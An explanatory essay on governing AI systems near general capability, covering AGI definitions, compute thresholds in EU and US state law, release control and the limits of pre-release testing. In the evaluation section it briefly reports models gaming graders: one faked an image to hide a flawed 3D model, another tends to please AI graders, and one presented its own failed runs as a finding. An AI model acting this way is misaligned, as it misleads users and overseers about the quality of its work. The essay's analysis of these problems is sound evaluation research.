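# Governing AI systems that approach general capability: testing, release, oversight and the public debate

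## What is being governed, and what makes it hard?

AI governance means deciding how developers test AI systems, who may use them, and who can correct or stop them once they are running. Governments do part of this through law, and the companies that train the systems do much of it through internal rules and customer terms. The hardest systems to govern are those that can do a wide range of work at or near the level of skilled people, because regulators built most of their tools for software that does one thing.

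### From single-task systems to agents

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can build software for that one task. It starts with records of past loans, each of which pairs facts about a borrower with whether the borrower defaulted. Engineers then adjust a program until its predictions match the records. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls this task-specific AI. Its developers start with a task and use data about that task to build a system that performs it.

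The makers of a general-purpose AI model start without a specific task. They gather vast amounts of text, hide words in it, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) each time it fills a gap wrongly. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. To fill gaps well, a model has to form internal representations of how words relate to one another, and these also help with many tasks that nobody trained it on. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its replies. A customer can steer the resulting model with a written instruction (a prompt) or adjust it with extra training on the customer's own data (fine-tuning). The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models mainly by the outcome. Such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and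 can go into many different products.

On its own, a model turns input into output and stops. An agent is a model inside a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model returns text that names a tool and how to use it. The program carries out that step, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop repeats, without a person having to give new instructions, until the model marks the goal as reached or the program hits a limit. What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and permissions as much as on the model. The same model could do far more damage with an administrator's password to a company's servers than with permission only to read one folder.

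"Frontier" models are the most capable models of the day, so the models that qualify change over time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed numerical threshold, and extends the term to agents and robots built on such models. Several laws instead use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because regulators can measure it.

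### How general is "general"?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. There is no agreed test for it, and even two co-founders of Google DeepMind set different thresholds.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, sets a very high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In January 2026 he defined it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all" (quoted in Gary Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). These include inventing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and founding a new genre of art. Hassabis also included the physical skill of elite athletes. His proposed test, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity,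 which Einstein completed in 1915.

Shane Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, sets a much lower bar. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A stricter bar, he reasoned, would demand things that many people cannot do either. To pass his test, a system must first match typical human performance on every task in a large collection, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to find any ordinary mental task it fails. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system minimal AGI. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that match the whole range of human cognition, including that of geniuses, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond it, though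 he admitted that every definition of superintelligence he has tried had some significant problem.

Suppose a system could learn an office job over a few months and handle the letters, charts and meetings as well as a typical employee, but never had an original scientific idea. If it did equally well at the other things people typically do, Legg would count it as minimal AGI, while Hassabis would not count it as AGI at all.

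Differences like this explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about dates. Legg said he often finds that people with clashing forecasts define AGI differently. In late 2025 Hassabis told interviewers that AGI was five to ten years off, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, perhaps sooner. Later that year his estimate was two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Marcus, who shares Hassabis's strict definition, expects no AGI this decade. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here, a claim Legg called premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. A law whose duties began "when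 AGI arrives" would therefore lead to litigation over whether it had arrived.

Present systems have uneven abilities. In December 2025, Legg gave the example of a system that speaks 150 languages but struggles to count the lines meeting at one point of a diagram, or to see that a car looks small only because it is far away. In February 2026, Hassabis used the term "jagged intelligences" for systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths if a question is phrased in a certain way (*Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Business Standard).

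Later accounts from 2026 also describe uneven capabilities. In November the World Internet Conference group reported continued gains in software engineering and found that some frontier systems had matched or passed human baselines, but only on particular types of task. Alongside the new two-to-three-year forecast, Tom's Guide still listed the gaps Hassabis had named in April: models do not update their underlying knowledge from new experience, they lose track of information over long exchanges, and they make basic logical mistakes even though they can write sophisticated code.

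No single item on such a list is likely to stay accurate for long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected slower progress. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing the weak spots he described. The overall unevenness looks more durable than any one weakness, and it is what matters for governance. Hannah Fry, who interviewed Legg, raised the case of a system that gets good at chemical engineering before it gets good at ethics. Such a system could be dangerous before it became "general", so a regulator who waited for generality could act too late. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a way to measure the distance to AGI numerically, which is more useful than a yes or no, but a total score can still hide one dangerous ability among many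 mediocre ones.

### Why the older rules fit badly

Legislators have already confused the two kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that describes AI as something that generates content and then requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output. That requirement makes sense for a loan model with a few dozen inputs but very little for a model trained on a large share of the internet. A New York bill has the reverse fault. Its definition describes systems that predict and recommend, but some of its provisions concern the theft of model weights, a worry about large generative models. Wang and colleagues trace the misfit to four differences between the two kinds of AI.

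It is hard to write rules for a general-purpose model because its uses raise such different problems. Single-task AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so a legislator can write one set of duties for all of them (notify the person, explain the result, don't discriminate). But one general-purpose model might screen job applicants for one customer, write bedtime stories for another, and draft contracts and code for two more. The worries there are, respectively, discrimination, age-inappropriate content, invented legal citations and security holes. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, and Wang and colleagues think that rules based on those come out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

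The paper favors regulating uses and consequences over technical triggers. For hiring or lending this seems right, since the harm happens in a particular product and existing law already covers it. It is less convincing for an ability that anyone with access to the model could use to cause harm directly, without a product in between. The paper accepts technical triggers as a last resort where rules on use would be impractical, where the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Much of the debate over frontier models is about what should fall under this exception.

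General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. To test the loan model, the bank sets aside some old loans before training and checks the predictions against what those borrowers did. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is known, and a second tester with the same data will get the same result. With a general-purpose model, testers have to choose which abilities to test and write questions meant to represent them, and the scores often carry over poorly to real work. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model can also alter its behaviour on what looks like the same task. Wang and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to assess, before making a model available, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the harm depends on users, products and organisations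 that the developer cannot see at that stage. They have a point about predicting harm, but a test can still establish that a model is able to write working attack code, even if it cannot show how often anyone will ask for it.

The third difference is which areas of law apply. Unlike a loan model, a generative model can produce text and images close to protected works, so copyright holders are suing over the outputs as well as the training data. Other plaintiffs have sued for libel over falsehoods that models made up. A more extreme concern is that a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Copyright lawyers argue case by case, usually after publication, using doctrines such as fair use, while officials who work on weapons of mass destruction try to act before any harm occurs, by controlling materials and relying on international oversight. A single AI policy would work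 badly if it required either group to use the other's methods.

The last difficulty is the long chain between the people who train a model and the people it affects. Suppose one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it on medical text, a third builds it into an app, and a clinic's patient gets harmful advice. Under a doctrine in American product liability law, the maker of a component is liable for an injury only if the component itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it in. The doctrine depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning changes the component, so the court would have to work out who altered what and whether the alteration led to the bad advice. EU law handles part of this by giving the legal duties of a provider to a business that substantially modifies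 a system or changes its purpose. Wang and colleagues think none of this excuses the company at the top of the chain, since there are only a few such companies and they keep control over the systems they release.

### Three jobs

Whatever legal route a government takes, the practical work consists of three jobs. *Evaluation before release* means structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards can prevent. *Control of release* means deciding who gets the model and in what form. A developer can use it only inside the company (internal deployment), offer it to selected customers, sell it to the public as a service, or publish its weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it (an open-weight model). *Oversight in use* means monitoring a running system, investigating when something goes wrong, and correcting, restricting or shutting down the system.

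The World Internet Conference report calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a standing option for people to take over, reduce a system's functions, roll it back or switch it off where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its review of 24 countries found most better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation or checking compliance.

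The jobs depend on one another. Without tests, the decision on release is a guess. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do most of the third job, because it cannot recall copies from other people's machines. The word "before" in the first job is also ambiguous, because a developer's own engineers may already use an agent every day, and it may need oversight well ahead of any public release.

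### Verdicts and decisions

Much public argument about AI is about a different question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Answering it means weighing medical discoveries, lost jobs, cheaper software, new weapons and some probability of catastrophe, over decades and for everyone. People who agree on every published test result can still reach different overall verdicts.

Suppose a developer finds during testing that its model can discover previously unknown software flaws. Someone must decide who may use the model and who must be told. Knowing about a flaw can help a maintainer repair a program or a criminal break into it, so the order in which people learn of it matters a great deal. The developer could give maintainers of widely used software early access for a fixed period, check customers' identities and keep records of their requests. Someone also has to decide how quickly to report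 each flaw to the people who can fix it, whether to tell a government agency at the same time, and when to publish the details. An AI enthusiast who wants banks and hospitals to keep running and a pessimist who expects a wave of attacks can both work on these decisions, and they might well settle on similar access rules.

Official documents already take this approach in places. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector" and directs agencies to protect federal systems and work with companies on security. The order gives these instructions without first settling which description matters more.

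The separation has limits. How long to keep a useful model from the public depends on how bad the attacks might be and how much people would lose by waiting, and enthusiasts and pessimists will start from different guesses about both. Some decisions, such as whether to train a much stronger model at all, depend so heavily on the overall stakes that they can't be separated from the verdict. Many narrower decisions can be. Whether the argument over the verdict pulls attention away from those decisions is an empirical question that the distinction alone doesn't settle.

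### A new name and an old definition

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which printed the full text, described the aim as shifting increasingly negative public perceptions. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The name change addresses public opinion of AI but does not change the rules on testing and release.

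Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the phrase was already a term of art, which Legg reserves for machines far beyond human ability. The order gives it a much wider meaning. Under section 3, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes the definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is the vocabulary of single-task AI, and the bank's loan model easily fits the definition, so the order classes it as super intelligence.

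The renaming order has very little direct effect on companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that it changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. The accord on controls and audits that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary, but it is far more relevant to how anyone tests or runs a model. The renaming is more likely to cause confusion, as federal documents diverge from the wording of state laws and international standards. Agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the government's technical standards, have begun to switch to the new name.

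The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems, and to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the current one. By early December, neither the proposal nor any press report of its submission had appeared. The White House may still have received it, since the order, as Arnold & Porter observe, does not say whether the proposal will be made public. Only Congress can enact a new definition, and doing so could change which products fall under every federal law that relies on the old one.

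In late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

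## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A law on advanced AI needs a test for who must obey it. Lawmakers have based such tests on five things: the amount of computation used to train a model (training compute), what the model can do, the size of the company, the product that contains the model, and what the model is used for. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires state officials to review its test every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what they must consider. Ideally, a test is simple to apply, shows developers early whether the law covers them, and lets outsiders verify the result. Lawmakers usually start with training compute, mainly because it does well on the first two.

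### Counting the calculation

Engineers can estimate training compute from two numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations.

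Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only part of the network. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number would give 9 × 10^25, which is five times too high.

The result falls between the two main legal thresholds. Once a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has that figure. California's threshold is 10^26, so the example model would need about 5.6 times as much training compute to reach it.

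A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation from one of the Commission's examples, 10,000 chips would finish training the model above in about 42 days. Developers have to plan for that much hardware, so they know before training whether a model will cross a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error and expects developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

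When developers add up a model's training compute, the Commission wants them to include the computing used to generate any private synthetic training data, even samples they threw away. They can leave out computing used for safety tests and failed experiments.

### Where a compute line goes wrong

Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Among the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above that threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and far less data is below it. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. For example, a system that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

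A more serious gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, and the Commission lets the developer leave out the computing that trained the teacher. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could get around SB 53 this way. The law would still cover a large developer's teacher if its training passed 10^26 FLOP, including its use inside the company. But the law requires a published report at release only for frontier models, so a company could avoid this duty by keeping the teacher in-house and selling only the student.

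Fine-tuning causes the reverse problem, because California adds the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model to the compute from the original training run. Curl notes that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might therefore become a frontier developer by adapting one for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute went into Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check. If officials ignored the original run, companies that build near-frontier products on open-weight models could escape the rules. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

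The EU's rule is simpler. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that allows 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. Airbnb would therefore not count as a provider. But removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the threshold is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous.

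### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

Regulators could instead cover any model with a particular dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. That would include the small, specialised models that worried Governor Gavin Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. But it would miss any ability that testers failed to bring out, and a company could avoid the rules by not testing thoroughly. A developer also learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it. Thousands of small developers would have to run expensive tests to show that the law doesn't apply to them.

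EU law combines capability with compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut this with evidence such as benchmark results. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Safeguards don't rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that it is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

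I worry more about the legal definition of "high-impact capabilities" as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition identifies the leaders of the field, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model that can help someone attack a hospital network this year will still be able to do so in two years, when it is no longer among the most advanced.

The power to designate models may also go unused for some time. By February 2026 the Commission had lowered the priority of work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

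### The $500 million test

California, New York and Illinois all combine the 10^26 line with a test of company size (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Anyone who trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer". One of these developers is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

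The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis justifies the threshold on the grounds that better-resourced companies should do more, while every frontier developer should meet a basic standard. Legislators reached the exact figure through bargaining, raising it from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns.

The revenue test mainly reduces the obligations of frontier companies that have little revenue so far. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but the compute threshold already excludes most of those.

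A laboratory could have $5 billion from investors and no product. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would still have to report serious safety incidents and, on release, publish a short description of the model. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or send officials its assessments of the risks from using the model internally. These exemptions seem misplaced for a company that plans to sell nothing until it has a very powerful system, because internal use would be the main risk until then.

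The affiliate rule counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a company from avoiding coverage by moving its research into a small subsidiary. But an affiliate is a company under common control, so a wealthy minority investor's revenue doesn't count. Government laboratories can also fall outside the rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies.

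Spending would be a better test than revenue for a laboratory funded by investors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million at average cloud prices. A cost test for a single model weakens as computing gets cheaper, and SB 1047 relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate. Total yearly spending on AI research and computing would be harder to manipulate, though outsiders would find it harder to check than revenue.

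### Products and uses

A product rule applies when a model is built into a regulated product, such as a medical device. It catches failures where they hurt people, and the regulator usually knows the product well. An amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows officials to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law protects people at least as well. But a general assistant has no fixed purpose, so patients can ask it about their symptoms even if its maker writes "not for medical use" in the terms.

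Use-based rules apply to what AI is used for, so an employer that screens job applicants with AI has the same duties whether the model is large or small. These rules do little against criminals, who won't register their use of a model. A business may also describe its system as "advice" to avoid rules on automated decisions. EU lawmakers postponed the chapter on high-risk uses, and according to a Council of the EU working paper, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until that chapter applies.

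In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Zexun Wang (2026) would give the organisation that deploys an AI agent the final say over each important action the agent takes. A bank, for example, knows its contracts, customers and approval chain better than the model's developer can. Wang still wants strong upstream checks on frontier models, which seems right because a bank isn't equipped to test whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

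### Getting more from the same model

A compute threshold works best if training largely determines what a model can do. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that training is becoming less decisive. They call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains".

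One source is more computing at the time of use, which totals of training compute don't include. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with four billion parameters that performed on par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers had it repeatedly merge its own draft answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens.

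Tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's steps) are another source of capability. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a scaffold's design is public, anyone can copy it without the large sums needed to train a frontier model.

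Specialised data or equipment can improve a model's performance further. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Governments hold secret data on pathogens and software flaws, which developers aren't allowed to see and so can't use to test their models.

Two further concerns are more speculative. Today's models mostly stay fixed after training, because learning new things tends to damage what they learned before. If engineers solve that problem, a model could drift from the version that passed its safety tests, or a malicious user could feed it poisoned data. Widespread use could also create risks that no test of a single model would show. If most banks used agents built on the same model, one subtle flaw could affect all of them at once.

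An obvious reply is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. They argue that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the maximum stays the same. I find this persuasive up to a point. But matching a larger model on a benchmark doesn't show that a small model can cross a dangerous threshold, and they also call for better measurements of whether it can.

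### Do the remedies reach the hard cases?

The paper proposes improving model-level rules first. Developers would test what someone with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do, and would repeat the test when new techniques appear. The paper also recommends governing systems, companies, agents and cloud providers.

If a security firm builds an agent on a rented model, and the agent finds far more flaws than the model could alone, a system-level rule fits well. The firm knows its own scaffold and can test it, and the developer can help by explaining what its own tests did and didn't cover. It is hard, though, to find the few systems that matter among thousands of ordinary apps. Some of the authors also work for a large model developer, and system-level rules move part of the burden from the developer to its customers.

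A company-level rule could require a new review before a developer lets an existing model reason for, say, ten times as long. EU law comes close to this, because the Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks continuously over a model's life. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Longer reasoning changes no parameters, so a developer could easily decide that it doesn't count.

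The last case is a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and adds a scaffold from the internet. There is no responsible system provider to regulate, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models. If the group rents its computing, a cloud provider might verify its identity or notice unusual activity. But they also acknowledge that this raises privacy problems, and heavy use may not stand out when many legitimate customers also run models for hours. If the group owns its chips, no cloud provider can make these checks. The remaining option is to make attacks less damaging, for instance by having DNA suppliers screen their orders.

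So the remedies work best on identifiable businesses. They are still an improvement, because those businesses run the strongest models, but they leave the hardest case mostly unsolved.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

I think a compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine. Almost every developer can confirm with one multiplication that they fall below it, and the few near the line can find out whether the rules cover them before training starts. Capability tests alone can't offer that. The AI Act's recital, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describes compute as an initial threshold that officials should adjust over time and supplement with measures of ability.

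But a fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable over time, for two reasons. First, as computing gets cheaper, more models cross it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Second, better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered, but would also exempt more of these capable models.

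Europe is already debating whether to raise its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the load on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update. If the Commission raises the threshold, it should first have a working way to designate capable models that fall below it.

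Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier strengthen the case for using compute to decide early which models to test. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing is most useful before release, and compute is one of the few things a regulator can ask about that early. Tests of the strongest closed models also give warning of what anyone may be able to download several months later.

Open-weight models also weaken the case. If our example model's developer published its weights, Californians could download a model that the EU presumes to be risky and that California's law doesn't cover. Strict safeguards on closed models would also only delay the point at which similar abilities became freely available. A delay of a few months can be enough to repair important software, but only if someone uses the time to do it.

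Newsom's expert group advised against relying on any single metric, and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any change to the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds.

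## What can tests show before a model is released?

A compute threshold helps a regulator choose which models to examine more closely. The developer, or sometimes an outside group, then has to evaluate them. Evaluations are good at showing that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. How much weaker depends on details that a headline score rarely includes.

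### From a worry to a number

"Cyber risk" is too vague to test. A tester needs to know who the attacker is and how much the attacker can already do, because a model that saves an expert an afternoon may be useless to a beginner. A more specific concern is that someone with no security training could use a model to break into a hospital's network.

Testers can't attack a real hospital to find out whether a model could do it, so they measure a stand-in, for example by counting how many of 50 programs with known security flaws the model can break into. This leaves out much of a real attack, such as working out which software the hospital runs and staying unnoticed for a week. The count can also overstate the model's ability if the training data included write-ups of those same flaws. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks a computer can mark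 as pass or fail favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, so their scores overstate what models can do in real work.

Testers next try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. Results from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday chores with emails, calendars and bills, suggest that the software around the model can matter a great deal. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, so a tester who tried only Claude Code would have underestimated its Pi score by about a third. Because attackers pick their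 own tools, testers who publish a result about a dangerous ability should also report how much money, time and skill they put in.

Scoring is easy for the 50 programs, because an attack either works or fails. Open-ended work needs a judge, and AI judges can be far too generous. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional did. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, when its makers tried replacing their human graders with AI, GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture while its 3D model remained flawed, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judges still ranked the models correctly, which is enough for a leaderboard, but a safety threshold depends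 on the score itself. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects a related problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a certain program on 5% of tries. A security firm would consider that rate hopeless, but an attacker who can try 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%, if the tries are independent. When every attempt must succeed, repetition lowers the odds. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will get through three runs in a row only about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.51). GPT-6 Astra had the best score on ShellBench, yet it completed all three identical runs in fewer than half of cases. That is a problem for people who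 want to delegate tasks such as paying bills, but it should not much reassure anyone worried about attacks, which need to succeed only once.

The testers then compare the score with a threshold, which the developer should have set in advance, as the World Internet Conference group recommends. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the score, with a launch date approaching, can easily find reasons to set it a little higher. The large developers' safety frameworks already link test results to particular safeguards.

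Suppose the threshold is 25 of the 50 programs and the model breaks into 30. With so few programs, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from roughly 46% to 72%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. The developer should have decided beforehand how to handle such a result. If the potential harm is severe, it makes sense to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Weak elicitation, or a test that poorly represents the real task, could easily cause a larger error.

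Missing results add uncertainty too, but testers can often calculate how much they could change a score. The Decoder reports that graders could assess only 218 of the 240 freelance projects for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, before the US government restricted access to it. The model scored 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the runner-up's 8.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a figure of 15.8%, which is between 14.6% and 16.1%.

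### Equal on the index, 17 points apart

It is hard to know how well a benchmark stands in for real work without testing AI on the work itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, already combined many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it also tested AI on its own work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 Epoch had expanded that attempt into a wider collection of its regular tasks.

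Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

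Epoch compared the results with the standards it sets for its staff. Hong and colleagues report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But they may have met mostly the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to automating the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then made the more serious mistake of presenting these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

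In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the benchmark index, but on Epoch's work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

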